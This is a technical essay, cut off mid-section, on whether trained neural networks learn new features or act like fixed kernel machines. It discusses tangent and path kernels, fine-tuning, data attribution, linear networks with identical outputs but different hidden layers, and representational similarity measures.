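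A performance gap between a network and its kernel, a change in the network's features and the usefulness of those features are therefore different things. Training on shuffled labels can change features a great deal without making them useful. A network whose initial features already suit the task can predict well even if they change little. The performance gap can come from random variation between training runs, as with the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10.

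### Networks drawn at random

Mingard's claim that gradient descent finds functions with about the same probabilities as random sampling also rests on experiments. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), he and his colleagues estimated two probabilities for each function f and training set S. The first is the probability that a network computes f once stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes each step using a small random batch of the data, has trained it to make no errors on S. The second is the probability that a network with random weights computes f, given that it makes no errors on S.

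The two probabilities correlated well across several standard networks and datasets. A tiny fraction of functions had high probability under random sampling, and training mostly found those functions. The paper concludes that SGD is not the main reason networks tend to learn functions that generalise, although it allows that the choice of optimiser may make a smaller difference.

This comparison is more demanding than comparing accuracy, because two procedures that favour the same functions also tend to make the same mistakes. But it does not examine hidden layers, so even a perfect correlation would not show whether training had changed the features.

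interstice, who had objected in the forum dispute that the tasks were easy, thought that Gaussian processes matched networks on very simple tasks and tangent kernels on somewhat harder ones, and that both might well fail on problems for which no good method existed before neural networks. The staircase results support this, since a Gaussian process has a fixed kernel and runs into the same counting limit. They are weaker evidence against the claim about random sampling itself, because sampling the weights of a finite network can still favour hidden layers that suit the data.

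He wanted a tangent kernel tested on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, but thought this would take too much computing. Adlam and colleagues reached 44.7% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version with images of 64 × 64 pixels. They name the number of classes and the size of the images as remaining obstacles to using the full set.

### The optimiser as another explanation

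A kernel may do worse than a network for reasons other than its fixed features. *Infinite Width Models That Work* argues that an infinitely wide layer already contains every unit that training could produce. Suppose training would turn a unit that detects horizontal edges into one that detects vertical edges. The readout can get the same result by lowering its weight on horizontal detectors and raising its weight on existing vertical detectors. The paper proves that a change to the readout can produce the same output as any change to the features.

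The paper's author, Sernau, then attributes part of the kernels' poor performance to the fact that they imitate SGD, while most modern networks are trained with optimisers such as Adam, which sets its steps using running averages of past gradients. In the supporting experiment, Sernau trained a six-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on web text and replaced one kind of block in it with several alternatives. A conventional tangent kernel had a higher loss than a block of the same size whose first layer stayed frozen. Neither learned features in that layer, so a lack of feature learning cannot explain the difference. A kernel that imitated Adam had a loss close to the frozen block's.

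The new kernel therefore closed the gap to a frozen-feature model. The paper predicts that the kernel and the frozen-feature model would both match the fully trained block at infinite width, but it leaves that test to future work and describes its own experiments as cursory.

Two of the results above limit how much the optimiser can explain. Arora and colleagues and Lee and colleagues trained their convolutional networks with plain SGD, and the networks with averaging still beat their kernels by 3 to 6 points. On staircase functions, a better optimiser would not remove the counting limit, because the new kernel machine still predicts by a weighted sum of similarities to its training inputs, and the optimiser only changes the weights. The theorem shows that an infinite readout can represent the right function, but a learner must also find that function from 20,000 examples.

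### Transfer to a second task

If two models do equally well on one task, training both on a second task can reveal whether they solved the first in the same way. Suppose a network and a kernel machine have both learned z₁z₂ perfectly from lists of 30 inputs. They agree on every possible input, but the network has a hidden unit that computes z₁z₂, while the kernel machine has only fixed similarities between inputs.

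If the second target is z₁z₂z₃, a network that keeps its hidden unit only has to multiply that unit's value by z₃, which is one of 465 possible pairs among the 30 inputs and the hidden unit. The kernel machine has to find one of 4,060 products of three inputs, just as it would have without the first task. Starting from the function it learned earlier doesn't help, because z₁z₂ is uncorrelated with z₁z₂z₃. The kernel machine also has to unlearn that function.

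Few experiments of this kind exist. During the forum dispute, johnswentworth found one study of transfer with tangent kernels that seemed to have worked, though the system was too small for him to conclude much. interstice read it and pointed out that the researchers had first trained a network on one task by SGD, then computed the tangent kernel from the trained weights. Any features that carried over could therefore have been learned during that training. According to the paper, the first round of training was unnecessary in theory but helped in practice because it gave the network good representations.

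## Kernels built from a network that has already been trained

Researchers can also compute a tangent kernel after training, as in the transfer study that interstice read. The kernel's features are then the gradients φ(x) = ∇f(x; w) at the trained weights w. Fitting a kernel machine doesn't change these features, but the network's training has already shaped them.

Most networks end with a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units, f(x) = a₁h₁(x) + … + aₘhₘ(x). The gradient of this output with respect to aⱼ is hⱼ(x), so each of those units is one of the kernel's features. If training has produced a unit that computes z₁z₂ from 30 inputs, a kernel machine with the trained kernel already has that product as a feature. A kernel machine whose kernel was fixed before training would have to pick it out from the 435 possible products of two different inputs.

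A linear readout of the trained gradients can therefore always reproduce the network exactly, by giving each feature hⱼ the weight aⱼ and every other feature a weight of zero. This readout exists no matter how the network acquired its hidden units, so a close match with this sort of kernel machine is little evidence of how the network acquired them. It is less certain that a kernel machine fitted to the training data will find a readout like the network's.

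### How closely the kernel machine follows the network

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this on image and language classifiers in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*. They call a kernel machine "faithful" if its outputs track the network's, so the term refers to matching predictions, not mechanisms. They fitted each kernel machine to the labels in the network's training set, not to the network's outputs, so the fitting did not directly force the two to agree.

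The full trained kernel is usually too large to handle, because it compares every class output on one input with every class output on another. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and ten classes, it would be a 500,000-by-500,000 table. The trace kernel compares only outputs for the same class and adds up the results, which cuts the number of entries by a factor of 100. It also rescales the similarities so that every input has a similarity of 1 to itself.

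Even the trace kernel took 389 hours to compute for ResNet18 and 1,200 hours for BERT-base, a language model. Engel and colleagues therefore multiplied each gradient by a random matrix that shortened it to 10,240 numbers. This projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, and it cut the times to 1.12 hours for ResNet18 and 22 minutes for BERT-base. A faster pseudo-kernel adds up the outputs for all classes before taking the gradient, and its projected version took 7.4 minutes for ResNet18 and 12 minutes for BERT-base. The comparison also included two kernels that use no gradients. The conjugate kernel compares activations in the last hidden layer, and the embedding kernel adds up such comparisons from several layers.

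To measure agreement, they ranked the test inputs by the probability that each model gave to the correct class. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both models rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.776 means that the models order about 89% of pairs the same way. They also report the kernel machine's accuracy minus the network's, in percentage points, and a coincidence rate for mistakes, which measures how often both models give the same wrong label to the same input. ResNet18 classified CIFAR-10 images, and BERT-base judged whether sentences were grammatical.

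| Kernel | ResNet18: τ | Accuracy difference | Shared mistakes | BERT-base: τ | Accuracy difference | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0.78 | −0.30 | 0.75 | 0.81 | +0.1 | 0.67 |
| Trace, not rescaled | 0.66 | −0.52 | 0.65 | 0.5 | +0.6 | 0.71 |
| Trace, projected | 0.74 | −0.20 | 0.77 | 0.80 | +0.1 | 0.61 |
| Pseudo-kernel, projected | 0.41 | −0.30 | 0.71 | 0.72 | +0.5 | 0.86 |
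| Embedding | 0.77 | −0.32 | 0.80 | 0.65 | −0.3 | 0.86 |
| Conjugate | 0.63 | −0.20 | 0.73 | 0.52 | −0.1 | 0.91 |

On ResNet18, all six kernel machines came within about half a percentage point of the network's accuracy, while τ ranged from 0.41 to 0.78. Judged by accuracy alone, the trace kernel and the projected pseudo-kernel would have seemed equally good. The two finer measures also disagreed with each other on BERT-base, where the conjugate kernel shared the most mistakes with the network but had nearly the lowest τ. Which kernel matches best therefore depends on whether one compares labels or probabilities.

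With the trace kernel, τ was at least 0.70 for all eight combinations of network and dataset. It was highest, at 0.88, for a small convolutional network that classified pictures of clothing, even though the kernel machine was 2.2 points less accurate than that network.

In another experiment, they put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled those images with a single target class. A network trained on this data gave the target label to test images with the square. The conjugate kernel machine was 3.5 points less accurate than the network on ordinary images, but 81 points less accurate on images with the square, where the target label counted as correct. Its features are the activations of the last hidden layer, which a network normally combines in a weighted sum to produce its output. So the features were probably sufficient to match the network, and the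 kernel machine had learned to combine them differently.

They also used the kernels to trace marked test images back to marked training images. For each test image, they looked up the five most similar training images and flagged the test image if three of them had the square. With the trace kernel, this caught every marked image with almost no false alarms. The version without rescaling did nearly as well, although its τ on marked images was only 0.125. A kernel can therefore be good at finding related training examples even when its predictions match the network's poorly.

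These results support the claim that a linear readout of the trained network's gradients is enough to approximate its outputs. They don't explain how training produced the features, and the conjugate kernel's failure shows that the network may use a different readout from the kernel machine.

### The path kernel

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, doubts that training creates new features. He argues that a network relies on predefined features, the gradients of a function its designer chose, and that gradient descent only selects among them.

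His derivation starts from the same rule for squared error as the theory of very wide networks: at time t, each training example i changes the output on x at the rate Kₜ(x, xᵢ)eᵢ(t), where Kₜ is the tangent kernel at the current weights and eᵢ(t) is the remaining error on that example. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the final output. The path kernel adds up the similarities alone:

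P(x, x′) = ∫ Kₜ(x, x′) dt

Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x, xᵢ) then gives

f(x) = a₁P(x, x₁) + … + aₙP(x, xₙ) + b, with aᵢ = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ)eᵢ(t) dt ÷ P(x, xᵢ)

Here b is the network's output on x before training, and aᵢ is its average error on example i, weighted at each moment of training by how similar x was to that example.

This has the form of a kernel machine, except that the coefficients depend on x, whereas a kernel machine uses the same coefficients for every input. Suppose there is one training example, and its error is 1 for the first unit of training time and 0.5 for the second. Input A has a similarity to the example of 1 in the first period and 0 in the second, while input B has a similarity of 0 and then 1. Both have a path kernel value of 1. But training raises the output by 1 on A and by 0.5 on B, and a kernel machine with a single coefficient for the example would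 have to raise both equally.

Domingos points out this dependence himself, but thinks the coefficients still play much the same role as in an ordinary kernel machine. According to *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022), it is still under discussion whether the formula describes a broader class of models. The theorem also assumes infinitely small training steps. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) removes that assumption by writing the network as a sum of kernel machines, one for each step.

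The larger problem is that the path kernel contains the tangent kernel from every moment of training, including any features that training created. The two-weight model f(x) = s(uv − 1)x from the discussion of lazy training has the tangent kernel s²(u² + v²)xx′. During training, this kernel doubles when s = 1 and grows by only 1% when s = 100. The path-kernel formula is exact in both cases. Because the formula holds whether or not the features change, it is no evidence that they stay the same, and the likelihood ratio is exactly one. The formula is also not a simpler approximation, because computing the path kernel requires training the network first.

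### Looking for features in the kernel's eigenvectors

Interpretability researchers often use "feature" to mean a direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept people recognise. As *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) explains, theorists define features through the gradients in the tangent kernel, which is more precise but less interpretable. Lin (2025) tried to connect the two definitions in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*.

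Lin computed the trained kernel for every pair of inputs in a dataset and took the leading eigenvectors of the resulting table. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every input, and the leading ones capture the strongest patterns in the similarities. A noun detector would also assign a number to every input, so one can check how well the two lists align.

One network had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 29. Earlier work had established that such networks compute sine and cosine waves of the inputs and of their sum. The kernel's leading eigenvectors fell into two blocks. The first block scored 27.5 for overlap with waves of the first input, and the second scored 26.5 for overlap with waves of the sum. Perfect overlap would score 28, and random directions scored about 1.8.

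Only the second result is evidence of learning. The first block overlapped with its waves even before training because of how the inputs were encoded. The second block's overlap started small and grew fastest around the time the network began answering unseen sums correctly.

Lin then applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, using 1,024 passages from simple stories. Lin tested whether an eigenvector could identify grammatical properties of the word the model predicted next, and compared the eigenvectors with an equal number of directions that capture the most variation in the activations. The best eigenvector did better than the best of these directions for 13 of 14 properties. For nouns, it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 99.4% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the best of the other directions. Lin stresses that these are correlations. No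 intervention has yet shown that the network's output depends on the eigenvectors.

### Fine-tuning a language model

Fine-tuning continues a language model's training on a small dataset for a new task. A tangent kernel computed just before fine-tuning contains the features produced by the original training (pretraining). If fine-tuning barely changes these features, the kernel machine describes fine-tuning faithfully, for the same reason that it describes the training of a very wide network faithfully.

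In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) treat similar performance as necessary but not sufficient to show that fine-tuning works like a kernel method, so they also measured what happened inside the model. They required the first-order expansion around the pretrained weights to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernels before and after fine-tuning to differ by a relative distance of less than 2. They chose these thresholds by hand, and the second is lenient, since doubling every similarity in the kernel would give a relative distance of only 1.

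Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. On 12 tasks the kernel machine consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance, but fine-tuning consistently met the internal conditions on only eight of those. One of the exceptions was sorting news by topic with the Adam optimiser, where the kernel machine did well but fine-tuning did not follow the kernel account. They suggest that fine-tuning with a small learning rate could have solved this task within the kernel regime, but that the best-scoring runs used a larger rate and left that regime.

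The wording of the task also mattered. One can ask a model to judge a film review by adding "It was" and a blank, then comparing the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". On some tasks, leaving out such a prompt widened the gap between the kernel machine and fine-tuning from 3 percentage points to as much as 16. For classifying questions by type, the prompt was just a colon, and with 16 examples per label the kernel machine reached 56.0% against 80.3% for fine-tuning. Their theory explains this by how much training has to correct. If a prompt turns the task into something a wide pretrained model can already nearly do, little error is left and the weights hardly have to change.

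*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites this work among the evidence that fine-tuning is close to linear. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) note in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that this isn't always true, and they make fine-tuning more nearly linear by penalising distance from the pretrained weights. Without the penalty, their bound on how far the weights can move grows in proportion to training time. With a penalty of strength λ, the bound never exceeds a constant divided by λ. However, their bound on the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation still grows with time, and too strong a penalty hurts performance on the task. A match produced this way supports a kernel account of penalised fine-tuning, but ordinary fine-tuning may still change the features.

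### Removing training examples

Each prediction of a kernel machine is a sum over training examples, and researchers can calculate how the prediction would change if an example were missing. To test whether the network's prediction would change in the same way, they remove the example, retrain the network and compare the actual change with the calculated one. This test intervenes on the training data rather than on a hidden unit.

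A model with a single weight shows why the test can reveal differences that outputs don't. The model outputs u on input A and u² on input B, where u is the weight. Training on two copies of A with targets 1 and 3 gives u = 2, where the model and its first-order expansion around u = 2 both output 2 on A and 4 on B. Removing the example with target 3 and retraining gives u = 1. The model's output on B then falls by 3, from 4 to 1, while the expansion predicts a fall of 4.

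*TRAK* (2023) introduced a popular method that applies this approximation to large networks, using random projection to shorten the gradients. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) show that, under their assumptions, refitting the expansion to all the data leaves the network's weights unchanged, so before projection the expansion matches the network's output on every input. But when it predicts the effect of removing training data, its error can be about as large as the effect itself. In their experiments, TRAK did not preserve the exact ranking of examples by influence, but it still separated very influential examples from unimportant ones. Their main theorems cover only models with fewer weights than training examples.

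Researchers usually score such predictions with the linear datamodeling score, described in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025). They retrain the network on many random subsets of the training data and record its output on a test input each time. They predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The final score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test inputs.

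In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) obtained much better predictions by calculating how the output depends on each example through every step of training. They removed random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and retrained an image network with the same starting weights and data order. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. The earlier methods aim to predict the average over many retrained networks rather than one particular network, which may explain part of the gap.

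The path kernel also follows every step of training, and its terms add up exactly to the network's output. But an example's term does not measure the effect of removing that example, because without it the weights would have taken a different path, changing all the other terms too. Ilyas and Engstrom predict the effects of removing examples without identifying any feature or readout, so their success is evidence about how training responds to data, not about what the hidden layers compute.

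The effect of removing a single training example is often smaller than the random variation between training runs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore recommends averaging over that randomness. *LoRIF* (2026) did so for the language model GPT2-small by removing each of 50 examples in turn under 50 random seeds. Including one run per seed on the full training set, this took 2,550 training runs.

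*Bergson* (2026) explains that most methods assume the effects of single removals add up, because testing every subset of n examples would take 2ⁿ runs. That assumption fails when the data contain repeated information. If two documents state the same fact, the model may lose its ability to answer only when both are removed. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundancy lowers the performance of attribution methods. For models too large to retrain many times, researchers often check instead whether a method ranks documents known to support an answer above the others. A method can pass that check by recognising relevant documents, even if the model would have given the same answer without them.

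## Linear networks with identical outputs and different hidden layers

Linear networks, whose units compute only weighted sums, are simple enough that we can determine exactly how far two models' internals can differ while their outputs agree. This is hard to determine for a kernel machine and a network because they differ in so many respects. In the linear case, both models are networks with the same layers, so either could serve as an approximation of the other.

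### Two ways to add two numbers

A linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output maps the input x to a hidden layer h = W₁x and then to the output W₂h. W₁ holds the weights into the hidden units, and W₂ holds the readout weights.

The copying network has W₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and W₂ = [1 1]. Its hidden units hold x₁ and x₂, and the readout adds them. The adding network has W₁ = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and W₂ = [1 0]. Its first hidden unit already holds x₁ + x₂, its second holds x₂, and the readout uses only the first. Both networks output x₁ + x₂ for every input, which is the strongest grade of predictive match.

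The two networks' hidden layers represent the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) differently. In the copying network, these inputs produce the hidden values (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose dot product is 0. In the adding network, they produce (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose dot product is 1. Deleting the second hidden unit reduces the copying network's output to x₁ but leaves the adding network's output unchanged.

Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix Q, and W₂ by its inverse, changes the hidden layer but preserves the output. In this pair, Q is [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. Researchers disagree about whether such changes matter. Klabunde and colleagues report that Raghu and colleagues wanted similarity measures to ignore them, because the next linear layer can always undo them. Kornblith and colleagues objected that training is sensitive to such changes, and preferred to ignore only rotations, reflections and changes of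 overall scale. Even if all invertible changes are ignored, some networks with the same outputs still have different hidden layers, because no invertible map connects them.

### The full set of solutions

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every way a linear network with one hidden layer can reach the lowest possible squared error on its training data. Their result holds for any training data and any training method, if the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output.

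They classify each direction in which an input can vary as relevant, irrelevant or unobserved. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with target 1. Raising x₁ and x₂ together changes the correct output, so that direction is relevant. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount doesn't change it, so that direction is irrelevant. If the only training input were (1, 1), with target 2, the second direction would be unobserved.

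Let USVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the least-squares map from inputs to targets. V lists the relevant input directions, S their strengths and U the output directions they drive. Every solution then has the form

W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ

W₂ = U√S Q⁺ + Ψ + Γ₃(I − HH⁺)

The first terms perform the task. Q can be any matrix with independent columns, and it determines which hidden directions carry the relevant information. Its pseudo-inverse Q⁺ undoes it, so the product of the two first terms is always USVᵀ. Pᵢ and Pᵤ pick out the irrelevant and unobserved input directions, which Γ₁ and Γ₂ send into the hidden layer. Γ₂ is arbitrary, and Γ₁ nearly so. Γ₁ can send some irrelevant input into the hidden directions that the task uses, as long as it leaves enough outside them for Ψ to cancel the effect on the output. HH⁺ picks out the hidden directions that the training inputs reach,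 so the last term lets the readout put any weight on the others.

Within this set, Braun and colleagues distinguish four families by what they keep small, measured as a sum of squares.

| Family | What it minimises, besides the training error | Hidden layer on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares solutions | the overall map W₂W₁ | almost arbitrary |
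| Minimum representation-norm solutions | hidden activations and readout weights | unique up to rotation or reflection |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | all the weights | unique up to rotation or reflection |

The first two families differ only in directions outside the span of the training inputs. If the only training input is (1, 1) and its target is 2, both x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ fit it. The least-squares solution is x₁ + x₂, because its squared coefficients sum to 2, compared with 4 for 2x₁.

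For the training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two minimum-norm families coincide. One member, the minimal network, has hidden units equal to 0.84(x₁ + x₂) and 0, with readout weights of 1.19 and 0. Rotating the hidden layer would spread the sum over both units. The minimal network also outputs x₁ + x₂, but its hidden layer does not encode the difference x₁ − x₂, so nobody could reconstruct the copying network's hidden layer from it.

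To show how much freedom the first two families have, Braun and colleagues trained networks to place 16 items in a hierarchy. Each item was a random list of 16 numbers, and its 31 targets recorded which categories it belonged to. A pea, for example, counted as alive, a plant and a vegetable. They then found weights that solve the task while the hidden activations, plotted as a grid of units against items, form a picture of an elephant. The 16 random inputs span all 16 input dimensions, so the training data determine a linear network's output for every possible input. The elephant network therefore computes exactly the same function as any other solution.

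### Two scores for comparing hidden layers

A *representational similarity matrix* lists the dot products between the hidden activations for every pair of inputs, which makes it the hidden layer's kernel evaluated on a chosen set of inputs. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the copying network's matrix is [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and the adding network's is [[1, 1], [1, 2]]. Rotating or reflecting a hidden layer leaves the matrix unchanged, so each minimum-norm family has a single matrix for a given task. In the hierarchy task, the matrix of the minimum representation-norm solutions had higher similarity between items that were closer in the hierarchy. The elephant network's matrix also had a lot of structure, but none of it came from the task.

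*Linear predictivity* measures how well a linear regression can predict one network's hidden activations from another's. The score is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the best linear prediction) ÷ (variance of the activations to be predicted)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction. Neuroscientists use this score to compare networks with brain recordings, and often take a high value as a sign that two systems process information similarly.

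Both scores can mislead. A fourth network, the subtracting network, has the same hidden layer as the copying network, but its readout is [1 −1], so it outputs x₁ − x₂. The two networks compute different functions, but their similarity matrices are identical, and the subtracting network's hidden layer predicts the copying network's with an R² of 1. The minimal network computes the same function as the copying network, but if x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, its hidden layer predicts the copying network's with an R² of only 0.5.

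Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with six inputs, 16 hidden units, two outputs and four training examples. They moved networks at random through three of the families, always returning to a perfect solution, and compared hidden layers along the way. Pairs of networks that computed the same function had slightly higher R² scores on average than pairs that computed different functions, but the family mattered more. When the functions differed, predictions were best if the source was a least-squares solution. When the functions were the same, predictions were worst if the source was a minimum-norm solution and the target a least-squares solution.

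The number of dimensions explains this. With two outputs, a minimum-norm hidden layer varies in at most two dimensions on the training inputs. A least-squares hidden layer also carries irrelevant information and can vary in all four dimensions that four inputs allow. A regression with four independent predictors can fit any values on four inputs, so it can predict almost any other hidden layer, whatever that layer's network computes. Real comparisons can have the same problem. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, a 2026 critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience, cites work by Murphy and colleagues showing that another common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), rises towards its maximum when there are few samples and many dimensions.

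Comparing similarity matrices gave equally unreliable results. When at least one of the two networks was a least-squares solution, the correlation between their matrices varied unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Between minimum-norm solutions the correlation was constant, but it was below 1 when they came from different minimum-norm families, even if they computed the same function. The score for one pair of networks therefore depends partly on which members of their families were compared, which is a reason to compare sets of implementations instead.

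Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between two such matrices after centring, and it can be close to zero for networks with the same outputs. For example, a network's hidden units might hold x₁ + x₂ and 10(x₁ − x₂), with a readout that gives the second zero weight. Under the same assumption about the inputs, its linear CKA with the minimal network is about 0.01. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that the score can tend to zero even when two networks compute the same function, and attributes such results to unequal scaling and to duplicated or redundant features.

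### What narrows the choice

All of these solutions produce the same outputs, so matching those outputs doesn't favor any one of them over another (the likelihood ratio is exactly one), and narrowing the choice requires other evidence.

Test error can't show which hidden layer a linear network uses, because the output on a new input depends only on the overall map W₂W₁, and many different hidden layers can produce the same map. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset still include ones with almost arbitrary hidden layers. Robustness to input noise can't show it either, for the same reason. Noise of variance σ² in each input adds σ²/2 times the sum of the squared entries of W₂W₁ to the expected error. This favours least-squares solutions but doesn't restrict how they divide the map between the two layers.

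Noise in the weights does distinguish between hidden layers. The hidden activations multiply any error in the readout weights, and the readout weights multiply any error in the hidden activations. Large values in either place therefore make the output more fragile. If the noise in the two layers is scaled suitably, the extra error is proportional, apart from a constant, to

(sum of squared hidden activations) + (sum of squared readout weights)

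Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this sum. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 2 + 2 = 4 for the copying network, 3 + 1 = 4 for the adding network and about 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83 for the minimal one. A preference for robust weights would rule out the copying and adding networks, but wouldn't distinguish between them.

This could explain why separately trained systems often develop similar hidden layers. Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure towards small weights, for instance from a penalty during training, may have the same effect as noise in the weights. They describe this as a bias of some training methods and warn against assuming it without justification. Their theorems cover which solutions exist, but not how often training finds each kind.

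### ReLU networks on handwritten digits

Nobody has fully described the solutions for networks with nonlinear units, so Braun and colleagues tested these networks by constructing alternative solutions. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, to classify the MNIST digits. They started from small weights, which encourages feature learning, and the resulting similarity matrix reflected the ten classes.

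They then altered the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, requiring only that the network's predicted label for every training image stay the same.

Four other changes preserve the output values themselves, at least on the training images:

- multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number;
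- adding units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero;
- duplicating units and halving the outgoing weights of both copies;
- changing the incoming weights along input directions that never vary in the training images.

Changes of this kind could also produce a similarity matrix that no longer reflected the task. The researchers applied the four changes to networks trained from eight random starts and measured the test error. Without noise, none of the changes increased the error. Noise in the images increased it only for networks whose weights had been altered along unused input directions, because the noise makes those directions vary. Noise in the weights increased it for the rescaled networks and those with extra units. The increase was smaller for networks with duplicated units than for the others, because the noise in the two copies partly averages out. These results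 agree with the linear theory, but they cover one small network design and four changes chosen in advance.

Ordinary training can also produce different hidden layers. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), two CIFAR-10 classifiers reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their final two-dimensional representations was only 0.55. Invertible linear maps don't change this score, so the representations differed by more than a linear change of coordinates. However, the classifiers' predicted probabilities also differed considerably, so their performance was nearly equal but their outputs were not. In the paper's experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

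### Refitted and fixed readouts

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. The subtracting network seems to contradict this result, because its hidden layer is identical to the copying network's, yet on the input (0, 1) one network outputs 1 and the other outputs −1.

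Their definition of functional similarity explains this. Two hidden layers are functionally similar on a task if neither contains information about the correct answer that the other lacks. They are representationally similar if the same is true of information about the input. If the input determines the correct answer, layers with the same information about the input also have the same information about the answer.

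In practice a readout can't extract all the information in a hidden layer, so Almudévar and Ortega use *usable information*, which measures how much access to the hidden layer lowers the best loss that a chosen kind of predictor can reach. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A hidden layer that contains both has no usable information about their product for a linear predictor, but a predictor that can multiply can compute the product exactly. The guarantee still holds for restricted predictors, provided that composing two allowed maps gives another allowed map.

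The measure of functional similarity is stitching, which feeds one network's hidden layer into the other's readout through a trained connecting layer. Each direction's score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the network that supplied the readout, and the lower of the two scores is used. The measure of representational similarity is R², used in the same way.

Across 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers, the probability of an accuracy ratio above 0.95 approached 1 as R² approached 1. Many pairs with a low R² also had a high accuracy ratio, so similar representations were sufficient but not necessary for a high ratio. The experiments never compared a fully connected network with a convolutional one, and they included no transformers.

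The trained connecting layer effectively refits the readout. The connecting layer can make the subtracting network's readout add x₁ and x₂ just by flipping the sign of the second hidden unit. The copying and subtracting networks are therefore functionally similar by Almudévar and Ortega's definition, since either hidden layer can support either task. As they point out, this definition doesn't require two networks' predictions to be identical. Braun and colleagues compare the outputs that networks produce with their existing readouts, not what other readouts could compute from the same hidden layers, so the two results are compatible.

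Two common similarity scores, CKA and canonical correlation, also compare refitted readouts. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that these scores measure how well the best linear readouts from two hidden layers agree, averaged over many possible tasks. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* stresses that such scores were never meant to show that two systems share a mechanism.

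In one simulation, Braun and colleagues fitted a linear readout to a network's hidden layer and kept it fixed while the network moved at random among perfect solutions. The error of this separate readout rose quickly. The network's outputs on the training data stayed correct because its own readout changed along with its hidden layer. Refitting the separate readout at each step would have kept its error at the minimum.

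Two networks can have identical hidden layers and identical outputs but different readouts. If both hidden units hold x₁ + x₂ in each network, the readouts [1 0] and [0.5 0.5] give the same output for every input, and any similarity score for the hidden layers is perfect. The general solution allows both readouts because the two units are equal for every input, so the weight on their difference doesn't affect the output. Deleting the first unit reduces the output to zero with the first readout but only halves it with the second. An interchange intervention on that unit would also have twice the effect with the first readout. Testing the readout therefore requires changing the hidden units separately, including to combinations of values that no input produces.

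## Modular addition: the same features read out in different ways

Small networks trained on arithmetic show that two models can share features but use them differently. The network Lin searched for eigenvectors had learned one case of *modular addition*, where the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p, usually a prime. With p = 59, for example, 40 + 30 gives 11. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can compare two networks on all of them.

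According to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found sine and cosine waves of three to eight frequencies inside transformers trained on this task. For each frequency k, such a network represents the number a as a point on a circle:

E_a = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), with w = 2πk/p

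Adding p to a brings the point back to where it started, so numbers with the same remainder after division by p share a point. Adding two numbers modulo p then amounts to adding their angles, as on a clock face.

Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove a component and measure the effect on the output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, point out that the original tests covered each step of the proposed algorithm separately but not the steps in sequence, where errors can build up. If each of four steps disagreed with the network on 5% of inputs, the whole sequence could disagree on up to 20%. They report that the algorithm also passes when they test the steps in sequence.

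### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks can use these circles in more than one way. They used the name Clock for the algorithm Nanda's group had described and Pizza for a new one.

Clock multiplies the coordinates of the two points to get the waves of the sum:

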